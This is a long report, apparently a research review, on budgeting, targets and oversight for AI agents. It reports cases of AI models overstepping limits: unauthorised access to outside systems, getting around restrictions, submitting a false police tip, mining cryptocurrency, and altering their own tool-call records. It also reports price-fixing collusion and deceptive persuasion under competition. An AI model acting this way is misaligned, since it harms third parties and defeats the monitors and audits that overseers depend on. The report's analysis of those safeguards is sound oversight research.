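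Acting on a forecast can also stop a run that would have finished within its limit. With a limit of 277,000 tokens, a controller acting on the forecast would have stopped the coding run described above when the forecast jumped to 282,000, although the run finished within that limit. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this risk by having their controller choose a low, middle or high forecast based on which had worked best on other runs.

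These results favour forecasts revised during a run over forecasts made in advance, but the median GPT-5.4 coding run lasted only 129 seconds. No manager can revise a budget that quickly, so software has to make the forecast and act on it. TokenCast takes about a thirtieth of a second per run. Asking the agent for a new estimate after every call used 166,000 tokens a run in the replay, almost as many as the runs under TokenCast's controller used in total.

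The system also needs records of similar work. On types of assistant task missing from its training data, its forecasts of the remaining cost were 47% less accurate than the agents' own, but with 20 examples of the new type, they were 15% more accurate. When a version trained on one agent framework (the software that runs the agent) was used on another, its forecasts before the start of a task were slightly less accurate than simply using the median of past tasks. A company that switches frameworks should expect worse forecasts until it has new records.

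### Can an agent manage a budget it knows about?

If forecasts are poor, a company might give the agent a total budget and let it decide how to divide it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *R³-Bench* with sets of six problems that shared one budget. The problems came from mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Some models used tools with a limited number of actions, and in other trials they answered in text with a limited number of tokens. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

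DeepSeek-Chat was given ten actions to solve six programming problems, and it noted that limit at the start. It used all ten on one of the easier problems: five writing and rewriting a program, three repairing errors in the file, one producing a version that would run, and one testing that version, which was wrong. It never opened the other five problems and scored zero. In separate trials, the same model had solved four of those five with two actions each, so eight actions could have produced four correct answers. The agent responded sensibly to each error but never considered moving to another problem.

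To see how common such losses were, Wang and colleagues measured how often each model solved each problem alone at different budgets, then calculated the best way to divide the shared budget. In 71 of 72 comparisons, the best division would have produced more correct answers than the model did, and in the other it tied. The calculation overstates what any agent could achieve, because it uses the results of attempts the agent hadn't made yet.

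Some of the budgets were also unrealistically small. In one condition, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six reasoning puzzles. In the trials with tools and the looser budget, which are closer to real work, five of the six main models fell short of the best score by 3 to 26%, with Claude Opus 4.8 the closest. Hy-3, a Tencent model, fell short by 61 to 81%.

A simpler method, used for comparison, gave every problem one sixth of the budget. For text answers under the looser budget, the equal split beat the models' own choices for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, and for four according to its detailed results. However, the equal split had an advantage because it got credit for a problem if any of several separate attempts had succeeded within that problem's share.

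The models' mistakes changed with the size of the budget. When the budget was small, most of the models that used tools missed problems they could have solved, mainly because they spent too much on others. When it was larger, they often made some progress on a problem they could have solved and then abandoned it. Models that answered in text did worse on the last problem than on the first, even though the order was random, because they spent the budget in the order the problems came.

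A simple rule recovered some of the loss. When software made the agent try every problem once before returning to any of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 4.1 of six programming problems under the tight budget, up from 2.6. The rule helped all three models tested on programming, where running the code gives quick feedback. Results were mixed in mathematics and reasoning, and Hy-3's reasoning score fell by more than half. A company whose agents share a budget for bug fixes could easily try the rule, but it may not suit a purchasing agent, which may get no feedback for weeks.

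### Training agents to respect a budget

Telling an agent its budget may work better if its training penalized overspending. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models to complete requests in simulated apps and, separately, to carry out instructions in a simple grid world. At every turn, the agent saw its total budget and how much was left.

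Before this training, the information helped the models little. With a limit of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of the app tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. The larger model kept to its token budgets less than half the time.

Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of taking the budget into account in training, along with training that rewarded success alone. Four of the reward schemes show the main differences:

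| Result of a practice run | Success only | Gate | Gate-Neg | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds over budget | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fails over budget | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 to 0 |

Dual's penalty grows with how often the agent exceeds a given budget and by how much.

The schemes lead to different behaviour near the limit. Suppose an agent that carries on has a 40% chance of finishing within the limit and a 60% chance of overspending. Under Gate, carrying on is worth 0.4 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the agent carries on. Under Gate-Neg, carrying on is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it gives up. Gate has the weakness that Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe, because an agent that is about to fail has nothing more to lose by overspending.

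The results fit this reasoning. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets most often but completed fewer tasks within them than agents trained with Gate. Averaged across budgets, Gate-Neg was 6.0 percentage points behind that budget's best scheme, Gate was 3.3 points behind and Dual was 2.9 points behind. Stopping practice runs at the limit left agents 7.6 points behind, probably because they never saw what happened after they overspent.

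Besides stopping early, the trained agents made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps. Under the better schemes, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The version trained only for success made about one call per step at any budget. The improvement carried over to budgets the agents hadn't practised with, to unfamiliar apps and to a separate set of assistant tasks.

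No training scheme produced agents that always kept to their budgets, so a company still needs a hard limit outside the agent, though with training that limit would interrupt useful work less often. Each agent learned to manage only one resource, such as steps or tokens. A company that rents its model would need to choose one that its supplier has trained this way. Lamb and colleagues took Gate-Neg from the published training method of Kimi K3, a large commercial model, so at least one supplier already does something similar.

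### From one task to a department's quarter

None of these experiments followed a department through a quarter, and forecast errors can partly cancel out when a company adds up thousands of tasks. Suppose each task typically uses 50% more or less than its forecast, and the errors are independent. Across 2,500 tasks, the error in the total is only about 50% ÷ √2,500, or 1%. A company can therefore predict its total bill even when it can't predict individual tasks well, provided hard limits stop the rare runaway task that would distort the total.

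Errors that affect every task don't average out over many tasks. If a new default model uses 20% more tokens, the total is 20% higher whether the department runs ten tasks or ten thousand. The department's bill also depends on the number of tasks and the price per token, which the experiments held fixed or ignored.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens per task | 500,000 | 450,000 |
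| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| Bill | $5,000 | $6,300 |

In this example, the forecast of tokens per task was off by 10%, but the bill was 26% higher than planned, and would have been 80% higher if the price hadn't fallen. In 2026, the number of requests by Uber's agents and token prices both changed by more than they do here, so better forecasts for single tasks would have done little to keep Uber within its annual budget.

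Keeping each task within budget doesn't limit an agent's total resource use either, because the agent doesn't control how many tasks people give it. People may give it more once they see that it is cheap and reliable, and a test with a fixed list of 500 bugs can't measure that increase.

A study to settle the matter would need two parts. In the first, perhaps 40 teams in several companies would record forecasts before each quarter and revise them every week for a year. They would forecast the number of tasks, tokens per task and price separately, so that two large errors couldn't cancel out and make a forecast look accurate. The researchers would then test whether the forecasts were more accurate than simply assuming that each quarter will be like the last.

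The second part would show whether better forecasts are worth having. The researchers would randomly assign half of the teams to a fixed quarterly compute budget and the other half to weekly releases, with the same planned total. Every agent would have the same hard limit per task, so that protection against runaway use couldn't explain any difference between the groups. The researchers would mainly measure the cost of each piece of work that a reviewer accepts, and also how often a budget stopped work the team needed. If weekly revisions made the forecasts more accurate but the accepted work cost the same, the company could keep its quarterly budget and avoid the extra meetings for managers.

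## Do relative targets work better than fixed ones?

A fixed cost target becomes too easy to meet when token prices fall. A relative target avoids this by comparing each team with peers that pay the same prices. Beyond Budgeting favours relative targets, but its founders were thinking of people, and comparing AI agents with one another creates other problems.

### Removing shocks that hit everyone

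In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) models an agent's result as x = e + ε, where e is the agent's contribution and ε is the effect of outside factors such as market conditions. The principal sees only x, so other agents' results are useful if they reveal something about ε. In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, Green and Stokey (1983) note that Holmström proved in 1982 that the group's average result contains all the available information about a shock that hits everyone.

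Suppose eleven agents answer customers, and the company measures how many requests each one resolves per dollar every week. Harder requests or a change in the model affect all eleven, and this shared shock has a standard deviation of 20%. Each agent's own luck has a standard deviation of 10%. The error in judging one agent is then

- against a fixed target: √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4%
- against the average of its ten peers: √(10² + 10²/10) ≈ 10.5%

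Comparing an agent with its peers cancels out the shock they share, leaving only the agent's own luck and the averaged luck of the other ten. An agent that is really 15% better than the rest will still miss a fixed target set at the ordinary level in about 25% of weeks, but it will fall below its peers' average in only about 8%.

The advantage depends on the size of the shared shock.

| Shared shock | Error against a fixed target | Error against ten peers |
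|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 22.4% | 10.5% |

Without a shared shock, a relative target is slightly less accurate than a fixed one, because the peers' luck adds error. With ten peers, it becomes more accurate once the shock exceeds about 3%. Measuring for longer also reduces the error more for a relative target than for a fixed one. If the shock lasts for twelve weeks, the error in the twelve-week average is still about 20% against a fixed target but only 3% against peers.

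The best-known relative scheme is a tournament, which pays fixed prizes by rank. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) compared it with paying for each unit of output and with paying a bonus for beating a fixed standard. If workers don't mind risk, all three can produce the same efficient level of effort. Green and Stokey proved that, for workers who do mind risk, individual contracts work better than the best tournament when no shock affects all workers, but the tournament works better when such a shock is large enough.

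A company can therefore do without peers if it can measure the shock itself. For example, token prices are public, so it can cut a $1 target to 50 cents when they halve. Peers are more useful for shocks that are hard to measure, such as a month of unusually difficult requests.

An AI agent doesn't earn a salary, so the part of the theory about risk and effort applies mainly to the people who run the agents. The arithmetic of measuring performance applies to the agents as well, because a company that gives more compute to its better agents has to identify them.

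Ranks make small differences look important. If the eleven agents are equally good, luck alone will, on average, put the week's best about 32% ahead of the worst. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined public results for AI agents and found that close ranks often don't support naming a winner. The agents may also have worked under different conditions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that scores depend on the surrounding software, the evaluator and the available compute as well as the model. If a company gives last month's winner a bigger compute budget, this month's ranking will partly measure the budget.

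### When every agent makes the same mistake

Subtracting the peer average from each agent's score removes the effect of a price change that hits every agent, but it also hides a failure they all share. Suppose eleven copies of one model each resolve 90% of requests correctly. After an update, all eleven start closing difficult requests without solving them, and the share each resolves correctly drops to 60%. Each agent still matches its peers' average, so the ranking looks normal. Human teams can share a blind spot too, but copies of one model are more likely to because they share their training and often their instructions.

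Mixing models makes the fault visible. If six agents run on the updated model and five on another supplier's, each of the faulty six falls 15 percentage points below its peers' average, and each of the other five rises 18 points above its peers' average. But mixing also makes the comparison noisier, since a price change at one supplier no longer affects every agent. Benchmarks from other companies can also help, unless those companies rent the same model.

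The most dependable remedy is a minimum absolute standard. The company could have people check 100 randomly chosen requests a week and investigate if fewer than 80 were resolved correctly. A drop from 90% to 60% would almost certainly trigger an investigation, and random variation around 90% almost never would. The company would then use relative targets only to choose between agents that meet the minimum.

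### Work without a clear yardstick

Sometimes a company can't set a sensible fixed target because it has no reliable scale for measuring performance. Lazear and Rosen argued that ranks may be easier to observe than amounts, as with managers whose effect on profit is hard to measure. AI developers have a similar difficulty when they train agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. A judge model may score every decent plan between 0.8 and 0.9, with random errors as large as the differences between the plans.

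Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, had the judge compare attempts side by side instead of scoring each one separately. They first compared each attempt with a reference attempt to get a rough order, then ran a knockout tournament seeded so that the strongest attempts would not meet early. In travel planning, research and writing, agents trained on the resulting ranks clearly outperformed agents trained on separate scores.

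This is evidence for comparing work side by side, but only weak evidence for relative targets, because one of the standard training methods that ArenaRL beat also measures each attempt against its group's average. ArenaRL mainly changed how the judge assessed quality, and the experiment didn't allocate compute or money.

### Token leaderboards

Employees at Meta and Amazon built leaderboards that ranked their colleagues by token use, and some colleagues used more tokens just to climb them. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes "Claudeonomics", which tracked token use across Meta's workforce of more than 85,000, listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user averaged 281 billion. Some employees ran AI agents for hours to raise their numbers.

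The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* estimates that the 60 trillion tokens cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or perhaps more than $100 million after discounts, and that much of this was wasted. At the $1.15 per million tokens that Ramp's customers paid in March, they would have cost about $69 million. Nobody has published how much of the use was useful work. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said the employee who built it had chosen to remove it.

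Amazon employees built a similar ranking, KiroRank. Staff reportedly ran trivial tasks to climb it (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told them that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several feared that managers were watching anyway. The company shut the ranking down on 29 May and told Fortune that it had been a test version used by only some employees. *Too much tokenmaxxing?* (heise online) reports that Amazon now uses "normalised deployments", a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.

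These cases show the danger of ranking people by an input. Tokens are a cost, and ranking people by how many they use encourages them to use more, just as ranking them by travel expenses would have led to more travel. A fixed target for an input encourages the same behaviour. Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and heise online links such targets to employees generating activity for show. A ranking can cause more waste, though, because employees who are competing have to keep outspending each other even after they would have met a weekly target.

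An engineer at Meta suspected that the company's real aim was to get people to use more AI. If so, the leaderboard may have worked. A company that wants to improve its software would do better to compare teams on the cost of each change that reviewers accept, and to check later how many of those changes caused faults.

### A market that removes the poorest agent

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a test market in which relative performance decides which AI agents stay. The market has 25 agents, which combine five small or inexpensive models with five skills such as coding and data analysis. In each round, agents post tasks, bid for one another's tasks and do the work. The buyer decides what to pay, but must pay at least half of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest, including its model and skills.

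In ten runs of 24 rounds each, the market produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task, after compute costs, as agents that did their own tasks. The agents in the comparison couldn't trade, so the gain may have come from matching tasks to skills rather than from removing the poorest agent.

Another version strengthened selection by removing three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate. Both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. Liu and colleagues conclude that more competitive pressure doesn't by itself improve the market.

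Measurement error may be part of the reason. When agents are judged on half as many rounds, luck counts for about 1.4 times as much. Wealth was also an imperfect measure of good work, since buyers underpaid for 14% of adequate deliveries. But the stronger version changed both how often the market removed agents and how many, and frequent removals also broke up trading relationships. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and no version let agents stay by meeting a fixed standard.

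*Diagon* also complicates the advice to mix models. Trade between model families dropped sharply when agents could see which family a trading partner belonged to. A company that lets agents choose or evaluate one another may need to hide which model each one uses.

### Dishonesty under competition

Competition can reward an agent for appearing to perform better when it doesn't. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated audience members chose between two versions. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in one method, on the audience's comments too. The table gives the share of outputs in which another model, GPT-4o, found a problem, before and after training that included the comments.

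| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

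Nine of the ten changes are for the worse, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no such material. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the sales test, which used 1,024 products, the increases amount to three or four more misleading pitches per model, so the effect is smaller than the percentages make it seem.

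El and Zou didn't train a comparable model to reach a fixed sales level. Exaggeration would help an agent meet a quota just as it helps one beat a rival, so the problem may be rewarding persuasion rather than making the reward relative.

A fixed target can have similar effects when agents that miss it are eliminated. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose memes to post in a simulated online market. In the high-pressure version, an agent had to reach a financial target to stay in. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. Sakib and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the elimination rule, and less to the reward or the threatening language. In their tournaments, where agents competed directly, the ethical agents finished higher overall. A company should therefore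 be as careful about what happens to agents that miss a target as about whether the target is fixed or relative.

Competition between agents can harm their work or improve it. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), extreme competitive pressure made debates between agents less accurate and less reliable. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, reports that some agents deceived their rivals, but also that competition improved product quality in a simulated market.

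### Price-fixing and going slow

The clearest example of collusion comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a contest run by the AI testing company Andon Labs. In the basic version, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In the Arena, several agents compete at one location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each agent's score is its final bank balance.

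In a July 2026 round, the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut everyone who kept the agreement. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

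Claude Opus 4.6 had also formed a price-fixing cartel in an earlier round, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start collusion in the Arena contest, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post about simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all the tested models used a message channel to agree on minimum prices. These results cover few models and settings, but they show that capable agents can collude without being told to.

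The Arena tests competition for customers, which isn't quite the same as a relative target. If all the agents keep to a price floor, they can all earn more, but none necessarily gains a place in the ranking. Under a relative target, the more worrying agreement would be to do less work. If eleven agents all halve their work, each still matches its peers' average. Lazear and Rosen assumed that contestants don't collude. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, warn that relative schemes are especially open to collusion, because agents that would otherwise compete hard have more to gain from an agreement. The Arena and auction experiments didn't test whether AI agents would agree to do less work. If agents did, a minimum absolute standard would limit the damage.

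Agents can also improve their rank by harming others. If one agent writes code and another tests it, ranking them against each other gives each a reason to make the other look bad. In their survey, Fleckinger and colleagues favour shared targets when agents' work is complementary, though an agent that contributes little can then go unnoticed. Comparisons are safer between teams that do similar work separately.

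Smaller prizes reduce the temptation too. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) showed that narrower pay gaps discourage uncooperative behaviour when pay depends on how workers compare with each other. For agents, this could mean giving the best team 10% more compute instead of twice as much. A company can also block messages between rival agents and hide the ranking from them, although hiding information may have drawbacks. In the simulated competition for resources in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents that could see their neighbours' condition attacked more often, but they also coexisted better and more of the environment survived.

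### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have given otherwise identical groups of AI agents fixed and relative targets and compared the results. It would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could randomly assign groups of eleven agents to four conditions:

- a fixed target;
- a fixed target adjusted for known changes in prices and models;
- a target relative to the other ten agents;
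- the same relative target with a minimum absolute standard.

Every group would have the same tasks, mix of models, total compute, measure of success and reward for meeting the target. The measure might be the cost of each piece of work that an independent reviewer accepts. During the experiment, the researchers would change token prices, make some weeks' tasks harder and introduce a fault into one model. Agents in a group affect one another, so the analysis would have to treat each group, not each agent, as one observation. Thirty groups per condition would require 1,320 agents.

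The main measure would be accepted work per dollar in each condition. The researchers would also need to measure whether extra compute went to the agents that did best on a separate hidden test, and how long it took to find the fault in each condition. Reviewers who didn't know which condition they were looking at would check for false reports, sabotage and agreements to work slowly.

Only half of the groups in each condition should know how the company judges them. If relative targets work equally well in both halves, their benefit comes from better measurement, and companies can keep the rankings hidden from the agents. If they work only when the agents know about them, companies would have to weigh the agents' extra effort against any extra cheating.

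## Do limits and human approval hold in practice?

A spending cap, a weekly release of compute and an auction paid for in credits protect a company only if the agent stops at its limit and people notice when a limit is wrong. Anthropic and Alibaba have published first-hand accounts of AI agents that exceeded their authority. In some of these cases the limit was missing or badly specified, and in the rest the agent didn't stop at it.

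### Missing and badly specified limits

The most serious cases involved a missing limit. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet. In four incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

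Claude's own conduct contributed to the four incidents. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of its task. A working block on internet access would still have prevented all four.

Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It found three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would not give a failure rate, because few of those agents had internet access to misuse.

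Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the main change, software that now watches for agents that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how a badly specified limit can fail. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide. It filled in and submitted the tip form, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page had described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The transcript suggests that Claude was making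 up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The police department's systems marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later and, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), told the police ten days after that, on 8 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. A list of forbidden steps will usually omit something. A rule against contacting any real person or organisation would have covered the tip form and whatever else the list left out.

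### Agents that didn't stop

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of the others, an agent met a restriction and worked around it:

- One model got an error from a university's public analysis tool, so it used a flaw in the university's server to finish the calculation there.
- Another twice obtained data that public bodies provide only for a fee.
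- Several models got around a length limit on their web tools, which Anthropic had set partly to block attacks.
- An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When it no longer had the copy open, it submitted the real form.

In another case, Haiku was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. It seems to have mistaken where the limit was, whereas the models that obtained paid data had run into the restriction and carried on.

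Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task, so a company can prevent some of them by letting the agent report that it can't finish and counting such a report as an acceptable result.

Anthropic considers the harm minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier security incidents. It has still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also dropped some public tests, taken others offline and begun to repair or remove training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. When Anthropic tested its new safeguards, they blocked every reported case, but the test covered only cases it already knew about.

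*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba's ROME model diverted some of its processors to mining cryptocurrency while it was learning to use tools and write code by trial and error. In another instance, it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It hadn't been prompted to do either, and neither was needed for its tasks. Its developers had thought the training environment was isolated, but Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers. The engineers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the alerts kept recurring, they compared the times with the agent's logs and found that ROME's actions had caused them.

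The developers then created training tasks with hidden security hazards, along with examples of how to complete them safely. *Let It Flow* refers to an "assumed" boundary around the agent, which suggests a limit was missing as well. The firewall detected the mining by monitoring where the traffic went. A compute budget would probably not have exposed it, because ROME used processors that Alibaba had already provided for the training.

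Training may make this kind of behaviour more likely. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compared a model before and after training that rewarded it for completing tasks. In one task that relied on a metered service, the trained model did more genuine work under both full and restricted permission to use the service. Under restricted permission, however, some of the extra work came from unauthorised use, and violations that raised the model's reward increased sharply. The comparison used only 48 attempts in each setting, but it is another reason to retest an agent when its model changes.

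### How well people review requests

Many companies rely on a person to catch what their limits miss. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

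One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. People in the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Software reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
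| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about an action beyond the task | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133. The third group's 67% approval rate leaves out actions that were blocked automatically because people had chosen "never". Counting those as refusals lowers the rate to 58%, which is still the highest of the three groups. The gap between the first and third groups is statistically reliable, but the gap between the second and third isn't after correction for multiple comparisons.

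In the second group, the software sent all seven excessive actions to participants for approval, and they approved nearly half. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have wanted. But among those asked to approve each action individually, about a third let it read their bank transactions, and about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet. The accounts weren't real, which may have made people less careful. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment.

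Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people notice a clearly dangerous command. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and partway through a session a dangerous command replaced one routine approval request. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

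The testers caught only six commands that the software missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, so an engineer at work would probably catch more than they did. These caveats give less reason to doubt the decline during a session.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They seem to pay more attention to one decision about the whole task than to a stream of small ones, so a company could ask them to approve the plan.

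Experienced users also review fewer steps. An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They may be moving from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. According to the study's text, reprinted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise in sessions without step-by-step approval may just be people changing a setting they disliked.

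### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each makes 10 requests a day. If a person spends one minute reviewing each request, the reviews take 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours a day. That is the work of over four full-time employees, and each of them may be catching very little by the fifty-first request.

Yan's participants took about eight seconds per request when they had to approve everything. At that speed, one person could review 2,000 requests in about four and a half hours, but with roughly the same attention as the participants, who let through 40% of the excessive actions. Some requests would also take more than a minute, and checking whether a $15,000 set of pumps is the right one could take an hour.

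### Review by exception

In review by exception, software examines every request and passes only the doubtful ones to people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the company's automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

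Suppose 20 of the company's 2,000 daily requests are dangerous. At those rates, the software would stop about 17 of them, miss three and block eight harmless requests. A person could review the 25 blocked requests in 25 minutes. Reviewing all 2,000 requests by hand would take 33 hours, and at the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test, people would stop about three of the 20 dangerous ones.

Human reviewers can still undo the benefit. If they approved the 17 dangerous requests as readily as Yan's second group approved excessive actions, only about nine would stay blocked. Anthropic's design partly avoids this by returning a blocked request to the agent with a reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way. It involves a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In a newer version, the software is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the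 company.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the history of that work. More specific instructions would help, and they take much less effort than reviewing every step.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. However, users chose which mode to work in, so the tasks may have differed, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. This is feasible if such changes are rare and the reviewer doesn't also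 have to handle hundreds of routine requests.

### Audits

An audit examines actions after the agent has taken them. It doesn't slow the agent down, and the auditor can look at a whole task at once. But harm accumulates until the auditor finds it.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is seriously wrong and the company audits a random 2% of its 2,000 daily actions. About two bad actions happen each day. An auditor who recognizes every bad action in the sample would take about 25 days on average to find the first, and by then about 50 would have happened. That may be acceptable if the agents slightly overpaid for bearings, but not if they deleted databases. The company can use software to search every record, as Anthropic eventually did, and direct its human auditors to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

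Auditors also need records that the agent can't change. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of a security breach by OpenAI agents, in which the agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

### Insurance

Hua and colleagues propose a way to compensate users when an agent breaks a rule:

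1. The agent's provider makes a promise that software can check, such as "the agent will email only these addresses", and deposits money to back it.
2. As the agent works, separate software records its actions. It sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record, which would reveal any later change.
3. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and puts down a deposit.
4. An independent verifier checks the record against the promise. If the agent broke it, the user receives a fixed payout and gets the deposit back. Otherwise the provider keeps the deposit.

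The provider has three days to hand over the record. If the record is missing or altered, the user wins, so the provider gains nothing by hiding evidence.

On three sets of test tasks, the system detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. The figure rose to 79.8% when the agent's software also recorded users' approvals and sensitive actions in a structured form. The false-positive rate was 7.4%. If violations were rare, occurring in say 50 of 1,000 runs, the system would detect about 40 of those runs and wrongly flag about 70 others. If users then filed a claim for every flagged run, most payouts would be mistaken.

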